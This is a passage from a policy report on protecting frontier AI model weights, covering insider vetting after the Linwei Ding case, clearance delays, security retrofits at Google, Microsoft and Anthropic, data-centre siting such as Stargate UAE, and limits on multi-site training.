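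A developer needs to commit to the building before the chips, however, because it can replace accelerators in a finished hall but cannot easily add shielding to the walls. It could open a secure site with the best chips on sale and rely on the air gap, guards and the limit on outgoing data until better chips arrived. Until then, the site would fall short of SL5, mainly in its protection against an attacker who had taken over a host or could physically reach the machines.

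## How long vetting and insider programmes take

Shielded walls and an air gap do little against someone the developer lets inside. Insider threat is the risk of theft, leaks or sabotage by such a person, whether willingly or under pressure. States have recruited employees of technology companies before. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said an engineer at Twitter had also looked up data on thousands of users for Saudi officials before fleeing the United States.

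A developer can keep most researchers away from the raw weights, but not the engineers who load the weights onto machines, replace failed hardware, hold the encryption keys or approve the programs that run in a weight enclave.

### The Ding case at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. A recruiter in China began writing to him in August 2020, according to The Wire China, a business magazine that covered his trial. On 21 May 2022, Ding uploaded 129 work files to a personal account. The same month, he first spoke to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, which offered him the job of chief technology officer in June.

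Google had guards, badge readers, two-factor logins and a system that logged certain file transfers. According to the original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), Ding got around the monitoring by copying text from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them. He continued until May 2023, while spending five months in China and founding a company there, Zhisuan, without telling Google.

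The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that the engineer took more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets about Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. He did not take model weights.

Google missed its first chance to discover the theft. In early December 2023 its security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded more files, and an investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding, who was in China, denied that he had another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. The investigator closed the case. Google checked his older activity only after it received a tip on 29 December that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. Camera footage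 also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was abroad.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*), but the trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

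The case is therefore poor evidence that China recruits engineers at AI companies, especially as prosecutors did not show that Ding had passed the files to anyone. It is better evidence that detection can be slow. Google has a large security staff but took 19 months to discover the theft, even though Ding was advertising his Google expertise to investors. An agent working for an intelligence service would presumably be more discreet, though weights are harder to move unnoticed than documents.

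### The five sensitivity levels

To reduce this risk, Thiergart and colleagues want developers to give every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the people who look after the weights. Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long background form for US government security clearances but relying only on sources that a company can lawfully use.

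| Level | Vetting | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the person and their referees | Also report travel and accept that some actions need two people |
| SenL-5 | Form, plus interviews with the person and their referees | Also follow special rules for handling weights and accept restrictions after leaving |

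The developer would rescreen people more often at higher levels, from every 18 months at SenL-1 to every 13 months at SenL-5. Monitoring would also increase, from periodic criminal-record checks to close observation of what people do on the most sensitive systems.

Ding's conduct would have broken several of these rules at the higher levels, and he would have been rescreened at least once during the 19 months. But the rules depend heavily on honest answers, and Ding lied when Google asked him directly. Rescreening might have revealed his Chinese company, but only if someone had searched for it.

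The draft also requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the secure areas that house protected systems. Only SenL-5 staff may enter unescorted. Important operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them at SenL-5. The developer can enforce this by splitting an encryption key so that neither person's part works alone. A spy would then have to recruit or deceive a second person. People do favours for one another, as the colleague who scanned Ding's badge did, so the second person has to understand why the rule exists.

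### What a private employer cannot check

Government investigators can ask about much more than a company can. The US Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* lists what its agencies examine, including loyalty to the United States and conflicting allegiances. Some agencies also require a polygraph or a psychological examination. US employment law restricts private companies' use of most of these checks.

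| Check | What the law allows a private US employer |
|---|---|
| Polygraph | Federal law bars most employers from requiring or even requesting one |
| Medical or psychological examination | None before a job offer; afterwards, only if everyone entering the same kind of job has one |
| Citizenship | The employer generally cannot reject citizens, refugees or most permanent residents over citizenship status, unless a law or government contract requires it |
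| Foreign background | The employer can ask about contacts abroad, but treating origin in a particular country as disqualifying would invite a discrimination claim |
| Credit history | The applicant must give written permission, and some states, including California, add limits |
| Intelligence files | The employer has no right to search them |

Existing employees have further protection, because an employer can require them to have a medical examination only if it is related to the work and necessary for the business. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A SenL-5 employee could still promise to keep secrets after leaving, but the company probably could not stop that person from working for a rival.

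Developers' lack of access to intelligence files may be the most important weakness in their vetting. A trained agent can have a clean criminal record, good references and a plausible career, while a government may know that one of the referees works for a foreign intelligence service. Thiergart and colleagues call their system the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance. They leave open whether it would be enough against a leading state, or whether developers would also need classified contracts, a way to receive government information about individuals, or new legal powers.

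Government vetting also fails. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while spying for Moscow from 1985 to 1994. Official clearances would probably catch some people a private check would miss, but a developer would still need the two-person rule and close monitoring.

### Clearance times and backlogs

To get clearances for its staff, a company generally needs a government contract that involves classified work. It also has to get its own clearance as an organisation before the individual checks can begin.

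An initial Top Secret clearance for an employee of a defence contractor now takes 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. Opening the case takes 20 days, investigating takes 97 and deciding takes 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. Intelligence agencies say their own hiring process takes nine to 12 months. The SL5 Task Force's six-month target for switching on SL5 is shorter than the wait for a Top Secret clearance, so a developer that wanted cleared staff would have to start the clearance process before deciding to switch on SL5.

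Official statistics can understate the wait. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days, down from 157, for the kind of investigation a Top Secret clearance needs, but counts only the fastest 90% of cases. That figure and the 97-day average do not cover exactly the same people, but if they did, the slowest tenth would average about 430 days. A developer should expect a few very late clearances in any large team. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, also warns that the government's clearance data has significant reliability problems.

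The backlog is growing again. The main investigating agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, had about 98,000 pending cases in January 2026 and more than 152,000 by the quarter that ended in June. The council blames a surge in requests and a rise in alerts from automatic checks on people who already hold clearances. Investigations have still become faster, but the backlog could slow them later.

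The council reports that about 80% of government workers who need vetting can start work before a final decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data. The SL5 draft also permits provisional access with extra safeguards. Provisional access is reasonable for someone who writes ordinary software, but riskier for someone with a key to the weights.

AI may shorten the wait. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official at the agency as saying that it had cut background checks from "months to hours" by using AI to make many small decisions and then pass the results to a person. But even if a Top Secret investigation took no time, opening the case and making the decision would still take 146 days at current speeds. Getting a classified contract, or persuading Congress to pass a new law, could take longer than the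 investigation or these other steps.

### What money cannot hurry

A private programme avoids the government queue, and a developer can pay for more investigators. The programme also has to vet existing employees. Suppose 500 employees need SenL-4 or SenL-5 and each takes 40 hours of investigators' time, a figure chosen only for illustration. Ten investigators working 1,800 hours a year would need about 13 months. They would finish just as the first SenL-5 employees were due for rescreening, so the developer would have to keep most of the team permanently. Twenty investigators could halve the time, but the developer would first have to find and vet the investigators themselves.

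Vetting cannot undo what employees have already learned. If an engineer who has worked for the developer for five years fails a check, the developer can end their access the same day, but the engineer still knows how the developer trains its models. The developer might also lose someone it needs mid-project. And if a state has already recruited an employee, that person may copy what they can before the checks begin.

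Foreign nationals are harder to vet, and many of the leading researchers at American AI companies come from abroad, including from China. US clearances normally require citizenship, and most permanent residents must wait five years before they can apply for it, which companies cannot speed up by offering higher salaries. Investigators may also be unable to check someone's early life in a country whose government refuses to help or gives false information.

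A developer that excluded foreign nationals from sensitive work would lose many capable people and still be exposed to spying by Americans, as several of the atomic spies were American. Singling out people by origin also damages trust. The US government ended its China Initiative in 2022 after mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, according to The Wire China. Staff who expect unfair treatment may be less willing to tell the developer when a foreign service approaches them.

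Reporting foreign contacts, asking permission for second jobs and withholding results from colleagues would be new to many researchers. Companies have grown quickly by letting staff read widely across internal documents, and Ding took much of his material from Google's intranet. A developer can change access permissions in a day, but people find ways around rules they think are pointless, and managers need time to learn which restrictions slow useful work.

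Finally, the developer needs people who understand how intelligence services recruit. There are few of them, and most learned this in government. Contractors already compete aggressively for cleared workers, according to ClearanceJobs. In September 2026, CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). An AI developer could hire a former counter-intelligence officer without a new clearance, unless the job involved classified warnings. The officer would still need months to learn what normal behaviour looks like at the company.

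A private programme might therefore take one to two years to build, probably less time than a secure site or a new chip would. But it should start before either, because the people who design the site and choose the chips will know their weaknesses.

### How many people should have access

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether a developer must cut access to the weights to a few dozen people. If each person with access had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of stealing the weights for a state, the chance of at least one theft in three years would be 95% with 1,000 people and 9% with 30. But a small group would attract more attention, because a state would know that each member was worth recruiting. If that raised each person's yearly chance to one in 100, the chance of a theft with 30 people would be 60%, still below 95%.

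But a few dozen people may be too few to run the systems. Keeping two SenL-5 employees in a secure area around the clock takes 17,520 working hours a year, or about ten full-time staff. Three sites would need 30 people, not counting anyone to escort repair technicians or do research. The draft also puts every terminal on the protected network inside a secure area, so each researcher who used one would need SenL-5 or a constant escort.

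A developer could avoid part of this problem by separating permission to enter a secure area from permission to read the weights. Hundreds of people might then work near the protected systems while only a few dozen could copy the weights, provided the software and locked racks reliably kept everyone else from accessing them. The smaller group would be much quicker to vet. At 40 hours per check, the same ten investigators could vet 40 people in about five weeks.

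## Why protection is hard to add to running systems

When a company that already trains models cuts access to the weights from hundreds of people to a few dozen, it takes away something that people use every day. Researchers load checkpoints to test ideas, and automated jobs copy them between clusters overnight. Those jobs fail when they lose access, and someone has to find out why and build a replacement.

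Security debt is the work a company puts off when it builds a system quickly with weak protection. Taking it on can be sensible, since a start-up whose model nobody wants to steal gains little from an air gap. But the debt grows for as long as the system stays weakly protected.

### How the debt grows

Google has spent years closing off its internal network. Its engineers concluded, "When ambient privilege exists, expect systems and users to become dependent on it." Ambient privilege is access that people get just by being on the right network. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) reports that some applications Google did not officially support had many users and worked only because the old network allowed so much.

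Moving existing tools off open access to the weights takes longer if staff keep adding new ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 300 tools and scripts rely on open access, staff write ten more each month, and a team can convert 15 a month to a safer method. The backlog shrinks by five a month, so clearing it takes five years. If the developer first stops staff from adding new ones, the same team needs 20 months. If the developer had stopped them a year earlier, when there were 180 tools, the team would have needed only 12 months.

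*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google had this problem when moving computers to a new, restricted network. At first, Google moved a computer only after checking that the user's tasks would still work there. New computers therefore started on the old network, and people could keep creating applications that depended on it. Google later made the restricted network the default and granted exceptions.

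Copies and credentials also spread. A researcher may copy a checkpoint to a second cluster for an experiment and forget it, or write a password for the weight storage into a script that others then reuse. The developer has to find all of these to close access, and large companies lose track of a lot. *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* (Saltonstall, 2017) reports that Google's migration turned up services that staff had thought "long dead". Intruders can use forgotten accounts. Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that the Russian group that read its executives' email in 2023 had got in through an old test account.

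### Anthropic's isolated-network project

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety and security goals with target dates. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of starting one to three "moonshot" security projects by 1 April. The candidates, listed in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, included a trial in which even researchers would use models only through interfaces that never expose the raw weights, and a trial of continuous staff vetting. Anthropic picked two other projects, a prototype of its main research work under extreme security and a method of proving which weights had produced a given output.

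The prototype was to simulate isolated networks at a very small scale, with a few limited remote connections and matching physical controls. Its first phase required only a list of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, due on 15 May.

On 5 May Anthropic moved the date to 30 September. It had decided to reassign staff to fixing a long list of weaknesses across its existing systems, a goal due in July 2027, and judged that this would do more for safety. It also said that, after initial discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

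The delay fits the idea of security debt, because repairs to existing systems occupied the people who would have planned the new ones. It doesn't show that the planning was difficult, because Anthropic chose to prioritize the repairs. That choice was defensible, since an attacker could exploit the existing weaknesses immediately. The doubt about isolated networks is stronger evidence because it came from the company that knows its own systems best, although it was based on early discussions rather than a trial.

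In October Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of the goal. It had built the prototype, explored the systems that would take longest to change for air-gapped work, made an inventory of controls, and begun to put those controls into production. It spent most of the effort running workloads in prototype environments to measure the lost productivity. It had not focused on physical controls, which were part of the original goal, because it preferred other work.

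Anthropic also planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", so isolation looks more feasible than it did in May, at least for finished models. Running a model requires few tools because requests and answers pass through a narrow interface. Research requires many more tools, and they change constantly.

The project is less useful for estimating how long a real isolated network would take. Anthropic has not published the costs or timelines it found, or named the systems with the longest lead times. One can also learn little about walls and shielding from a software prototype. Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres to its roadmap in October, as it began to build more of its own.

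### Google after Operation Aurora

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack from China that had stolen some of its intellectual property. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed the attack four weeks later and reported that at least twenty other large companies had also been targeted. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora. The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), a US government panel that investigated serious breaches, reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the attackers wanted to know where companies kept the source code for their login systems, which engineers worked on it and how the companies managed their keys.

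At the time, a computer on Google's office network could reach internal services directly. After the attack, Google began to redesign how employees get to those services, according to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a web page about the resulting system, BeyondCorp. Under BeyondCorp, a computer gets no access just from being on a particular network. Google checks the user and the device at every request and encrypts the traffic. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) also gives other reasons for the change, including staff who worked away from the office and contractors who needed only a few services.

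Saltonstall dates the start of the project to 2010. Google first spent years giving each device a certificate to prove its identity and making the network check it. Several more years passed before Google could use its inventory of devices to decide what each one could reach. Once Google had put its web applications behind a gateway that made the checks, it moved over half of its computers to the restricted network within a year.

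The remaining cases were hard. Some staff used shared file servers that did not encrypt or authenticate traffic well enough, and design software depended on those servers. Google gave the users of such systems temporary exceptions, which lasted much longer than planned. Gonçalves and colleagues report that management support faded after the early success, that work on the difficult cases was underfunded, and that Google shut down the data analysis it had used to find them. The number of people with exceptions then grew, and some of them worked in financial operations or physical security.

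During the pandemic, Google moved many of these people to a virtual private network (VPN), which gives a remote computer some of the access it would have in the office. This was a compromise, because the VPN still gave computers access partly because they were on the right network. In June 2023, thirteen years after the project began, Google had not finished moving users off the VPN.

An AI developer could probably go faster. It has far fewer employees and newer software, and Google made little effort for part of those thirteen years. Google also took great care not to interrupt anyone's work, while a developer that feared losing its weights might accept some disruption. But an air gap is a more demanding goal, because it rules out reaching internal applications from the public internet, which BeyondCorp allows.

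### Microsoft after the 2023 email breach

In 2023, a Chinese-linked group read email hosted by Microsoft, helped by a retrofit that Microsoft had not finished. The group had a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's login system used to sign the tokens that prove who a user is. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021.

The key belonged to the login system for consumer accounts, which Microsoft had designed more than twenty years earlier. Replacing a system's keys is a security measure. Microsoft had automated it for business accounts and intended to do the same for consumer accounts, but staff still replaced the consumer keys by hand. In 2021 the manual process led to a major outage, and Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether.

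A consumer key should not have worked on business accounts. But customers had asked for a single list of valid keys, and Microsoft had not properly updated its software to tell the two kinds apart, so the intruders could use the old key to get into almost any account on Microsoft's business email service. The CSRB concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, finished automating the process and set up alerts for old keys.

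Once Microsoft knew about the problem, it quickly revoked the stolen key, replaced others and corrected the software, all between 24 June and 3 July 2023. But it could not recover logs it had never kept, and nine months after discovering the intrusion it still did not know how the group had obtained the key. Similarly, an AI developer that starts detailed logging today cannot use those logs to find out who copied a checkpoint last year.

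In November 2023 Microsoft launched a company-wide repair programme, the Secure Future Initiative. By April 2025 it had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). At that point, five of the programme's 28 objectives were nearing completion. Microsoft had also removed 6.3 million tenants, the separate spaces in its cloud that hold an organisation's accounts and data.

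Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as complete and three more as nearly complete, 32 months after the initiative's launch. Microsoft sometimes changes the objectives, so the counts are not strictly comparable between reports. An AI developer would also need far less labour than Microsoft, which serves more than a billion customers. But the slow progress is still striking, given Microsoft's wealth and the pressure it faced from a public scandal.

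### Retrofits that worked

These cases also give some reason for hope. Google moved most of its staff to a new way of working without stopping the company. In 2017 Peck and colleagues reported that BeyondCorp accounted for 0.3% of the problems handled by Google's technical support, down from 0.8% at first. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that sign-in methods designed to resist phishing now protect 99.97% of the company's combinations of user and device.

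There is some evidence that retrofits help even against states. Google's analysts linked at least one entity tied to the 2023 intruders to the group behind Operation Aurora. After Aurora, Google overhauled its login system, automating key replacement where possible and recording many of the credentials it issued so that it could recognise forgeries. The CSRB found that the other major cloud providers had also worked to address the threat, but that Microsoft had not done enough. Microsoft had put off the work, and it was the company that lost its key. A comparison of so few companies proves little, especially as other intrusions may have gone undetected.

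AI may also speed up retrofits. Microsoft has built a system of AI agents that examines a cloud service's code, accounts and network together, looking for weaknesses that an intruder could combine. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings. AI agents could probably also rewrite many of the scripts that depend on open access, though the developer would then have to control what the agents could reach.

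A partial retrofit is less valuable when the thief needs to succeed only once. Microsoft has been removing stored credentials that would let an intruder move from one part of its systems to another, and it raised the share of its systems isolated in this way from about 94% in April 2025 to 98.7% in July 2026. Suppose a developer did equally well and closed 987 of 1,000 routes to its weights. An intruder who could try only ten routes at random would have about a 12% chance of finding an open one, but a state with time to check all 1,000 would find the 13 that were still open.

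The routes left open will also probably be the ones that are hardest to close. At Google, they served specialised work that was hard to move, some of it critical to the business. At an AI developer, they might be used by the engineers who repair training runs at night and need broad access to the weights.

### What a developer can change in months

How long a change takes depends largely on how many people have to alter their work. A central team can revoke a key by itself, but Microsoft needs the cooperation of the teams that run its services to put every service's logs into one format. In November 2025, it reported that just over 72% of services complied.

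| Change | Company | Time | Result by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a stolen key and correct the login software | Microsoft | 10 days | Complete |
| Sign all internal model outputs | Anthropic | About 6 months | Complete |
| Move login signing keys into secure hardware | Microsoft | About 10 months | Complete for the two main login systems |
| Introduce phishing-resistant sign-in | Microsoft | 17 months | 92% of employee accounts |
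| Put security logs into one format | Microsoft | 2 years | Just over 72% of services |
| Stop trusting computers for being on the office network | Google | 13 years | Some VPN uses left |

Microsoft's times, except the one for the stolen key, start at the launch of its programme, although some of the work began earlier. Anthropic's figure comes from its other moonshot project, on proving which weights produced an output. The company signed all model outputs in its internal traffic between April and September 2026, and the signatures have already exposed one harmless fault.

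A developer that has neglected its security can therefore improve it substantially in six months to a year. It can tighten access rules, start logging, and allow only signed programs to access the weights. Code signing especially suits a central team. By November 2025, Microsoft had restricted code signing almost entirely to the accounts that run its production systems. These measures would help against criminals and careless insiders, and would make attacks by a state harder.

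Changing the layout of a network takes years, mainly because so much software assumes the old one. Buildings and chips are even harder to change, because the developer usually has to replace them. A developer that does the quick work first could also waste some of it, for example by securing a rented data hall that it later has to leave.

### Starting again in a clean environment

Google considered tightening its old network by blocking direct access to one server after another, but decided this would be hard to coordinate and more likely to interrupt people's work. Instead it built a second network in its final, restricted form and moved computers to it in stages. Before each move, a program on the computer recorded which traffic the new network would block, so engineers could fix the problem while the user kept working as before.

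An AI developer could likewise train its next model only on a separate, isolated cluster. This would keep the model away from intruders in the old network, and the developer would not have to search for stray copies of the model's weights. The cluster would also start without forgotten accounts or permissions. Each new model needs a new training run, which gives AI developers a natural time to switch that Google lacked.

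The clean cluster removes the old access, but researchers will still want the tools they had before, and the developer must rebuild each one or persuade people to do without it. Google's restricted network was strict from its first day, yet Google soon had to make exceptions for printers and for direct connections between machines. Like the exceptions for individual users, these lasted far longer than expected. A developer that does the same with an isolated cluster starts to build up new security debt as soon as the cluster opens.

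Gonçalves and colleagues recommend that every exception expire unless someone renews it, and that a named team be responsible for each. A cluster that people can work in comfortably also needs fewer exceptions. The May 2026 version of the SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for security rules that allow for productivity and can change as AI development does.

The developer would also have to run two environments for some time. The old one would still hold earlier models, which may be worth stealing, and the staff who protect it could not all move to the new one. Anthropic faced an early case of this conflict in May, when it chose between repairing its existing systems and planning an isolated network.

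A clean environment therefore avoids much of the debt if it is ready, with working tools, before the training run begins. If it is late, the developer must delay the model or train it on the old cluster, and under commercial pressure will probably do the latter. To be ready in time, the environment also needs its own hall and supply of accelerators, which a company that rents its computing may not be free to arrange.

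## How sites and compute contracts fix what security is possible

Frontier developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies, which often rent the buildings from specialist landlords. A developer looking for a new campus mainly wants power and chips quickly. When it signs the contract, it also accepts the site's location, owner, workforce and equipment, and it may have to keep some of these for as long as it uses the building.

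### What a developer accepts when it signs

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, published figures in early 2025 that help explain why developers hurry to build data centres. Building one cost about $45,000 per H100 accelerator, or $11,250 a year over four years, and electricity added only about 5% to that. At those prices, a company that left 100,000 chips idle for six months would waste about $560 million. Developers therefore tend to build wherever they can get power soonest, and few would reject a site that has power just because it is next to a public road.

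| Choice | Why it matters for the weights | What a later change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Its government can enter the building or put pressure on staff | A new site |
| Distance from public land | Stray signals weaken with distance, and guards have more time to react | Buying the neighbouring land, if the owner will sell |
| Owner and staff | Technicians can touch the machines | A new contract and newly vetted staff |
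| Shared tenants | Other companies' employees and equipment are in the building | Buying out their leases or waiting for them to end |
| Equipment suppliers | A tampered part can let an outsider in | Replacing parts or whole servers |
| Chip generation | Some protections have to be in the chip's circuits | Replacing the accelerators |

Distance weakens a signal but cannot replace shielding. In open space, moving the fence from 100 metres to a kilometre away cuts a signal's power at the fence a hundredfold, or by 20 decibels. The SL5 draft calls for a 100-decibel reduction from the rack enclosures alone. Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to consider outer layers such as fences and controlled areas when they choose a site, since these give guards a chance to stop intruders before they reach the secure zone.

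Suppliers are hard to change because there are few of them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, reports that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of baseboard management controllers. Every server has one of these small chips, which monitors temperature and power and keeps working when the main computer is off. An attacker who controls it has a privileged position inside the server. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the network that connects these controllers as one of the most sensitive parts of a site, and notes that buyers have little bargaining power over AI hardware.

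The choice of chip also affects security for years. If a company spreads the cost of its accelerators over four years, those it installs in late 2026 will still be in use in 2030. Blackwell chips, whose memory protection depends on the host computer, would have that weakness the whole time.

### A leased campus in the United States

At a leased campus, one company may own the building, another the computers, and a third the model. At OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, the data-centre company Crusoe developed the site and Oracle supplies the computing.

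The people who can reach the machines include the landlord's guards, electricians and cooling engineers, the cloud company's technicians, and repair staff from equipment makers. The developer employs none of them, so its vetting programme does not cover them. Under the SL5 draft, each would need a constant escort from the developer's most thoroughly vetted staff. Escorts could be needed many times a day. At the rate of unexpected interruptions Meta had while training Llama 3, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 47 a day, and many of these would need a technician in the hall.

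Harris and Harris found no common security standard for data centres, so operators mostly follow the requirements in their customers' contracts. In November 2024 they visited a data centre with former special forces and intelligence personnel and found its security very uneven. It was hard to take photographs in the data halls, but the visitors thought that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put the $2 billion facility out of action for at least six months. That estimate concerns sabotage rather than theft, but an operator that has overlooked such a cheap attack may well have also overlooked ways to steal from the site over a long period.

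The study has limits as evidence. It draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, but it names few of them and many passages are redacted. It describes only one site visit in detail, and it favours much deeper government involvement in AI. It also repeats a claim by insiders that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. Outsiders cannot check that claim, so it does not confirm any theft.

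In an interview, an unnamed expert who works with frontier developers said that SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". The expert thought SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres, and several other interviewees agreed. Two named sources make that view more credible. The SL5 draft calls for shielding to be included in the original construction, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which drew on 21 experts, found that including security from the outset is simpler, cheaper and sometimes necessary.

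A leased US campus could probably reach SL3 without rebuilding, because most of the work is in software, procedures and contract terms. SL4 seems possible if the developer is the only tenant and the landlord accepts its rules on who may enter. It would be much harder in a shared building, where a state could place an agent with another tenant. A campus cannot reach SL5 unless the builders put in the shielding at the start.

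A developer can remove some of these outsiders by building its own data centres. Anthropic is doing more of this, and on 19 October 2026 it added physical security for data centres and "platform security" to a list of improvements, most of which it aims to finish by 1 July 2027. It said both matter more as it builds its own sites and uses more "bare-metal" machines, which it runs without a cloud company's software layer. Using bare metal in another company's building reduces what the provider's administrators can do remotely, but its technicians can still touch the hardware. Owning the building removes those technicians, though Anthropic then has to find and vet its own. Construction is already under way, so some layouts may be final before July 2027.

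### Stargate UAE

The Gulf offers developers cheap energy and large amounts of capital. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project, and the first phase is a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE.

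The first buildings at Stargate UAE went up so quickly that a developer wanting different walls would have had to ask for them almost immediately. In December 2025, The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* reported that more than 5,000 workers were on site. A year later, G42's subsidiary Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. That was a few months late, but only about 19 months after the project's unveiling.

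TechGist Africa's *G42's Stargate UAE* reports that G42 is developing the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate it with Nvidia's GB300 systems. American companies would therefore run the computers in an Emirati company's building. The rest of the campus may have other tenants, since G42 was in advanced talks with companies including Google and Microsoft in October 2025, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025).

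The landlord, G42, is also close to the state. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls it, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The UAE's government could order an inspection, refuse a visa to an American guard or recruit a local technician, and a contract with G42 would offer limited protection against these. Nothing public suggests that the UAE plans to take anyone's weights, and it would risk its access to American chips if caught.

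The other concern is China. In autumn 2025, Maccioni reported for Reuters that the governments had not finalised the campus deal because of security worries about the UAE's close ties to China. The UAE has agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. If it keeps that promise, China will have fewer ways to get access to the campus, though Chinese intelligence could still try to recruit people who work there.

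The United States has published very little about the security it requires. In November 2025 it let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, provided the company met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called this a "vague mandate" and urged the government to publish the details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the conditions protect weights or are mainly meant to stop G42 from passing chips to China.

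The government has since given up one way of enforcing such conditions. On 10 July 2026 it let approved companies in the UAE, including G42 and the local operations of several American firms, import AI chips without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). It no longer reviews each sale to these companies, though it can still set conditions when it approves them.

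Stargate UAE could probably reach SL3 against criminals, much as an American campus could. SL4 would be harder, because a foreign state might get help from the landlord's staff or the host government. The site probably could not reach SL5 while a foreign security official controls the building, however well G42 shielded it. The best protection would be to keep the most dangerous models elsewhere. But Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the completed cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. Running those models locally would mean keeping their weights there.

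War has also made the location more dangerous. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's armed forces then released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The UAE has just finished two buildings there and cannot move them, but Reuters reported in September that it would probably spread the rest of the campus across the country, possibly with some facilities underground or inside mountains. Work on the first phase would continue at the current site with added protection from air attack.

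### Training across several sites

Spreading a campus out protects it from missiles but makes the weights harder to protect. The SL5 draft keeps each weight enclave in a single facility and forbids direct network links between enclaves. Staff must use encrypted drives to move anything too large for the limit on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions might rule out training one model across distant sites.

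Ordinary training across two sites needs constant communication between them. Each site works on different data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The sites then combine these changes, called gradients, so that both copies of the model stay the same. For a one-trillion-parameter model, each exchange takes about two terabytes at two bytes per weight. An exchange every ten seconds would need a link of 1.6 terabits per second. Under a limit of 100 kilobits per second, a single exchange would take about five years.

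A courier could carry two terabytes between sites in a few hours, so the sites could combine their work once a day. If each training step took ten seconds, each site would take 8,640 steps between exchanges, and the two copies of the model would diverge. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers showed that groups of machines could take 500 steps between exchanges with little loss of performance, but their models were small. Daily exchanges would be about 17 times less frequent than that.

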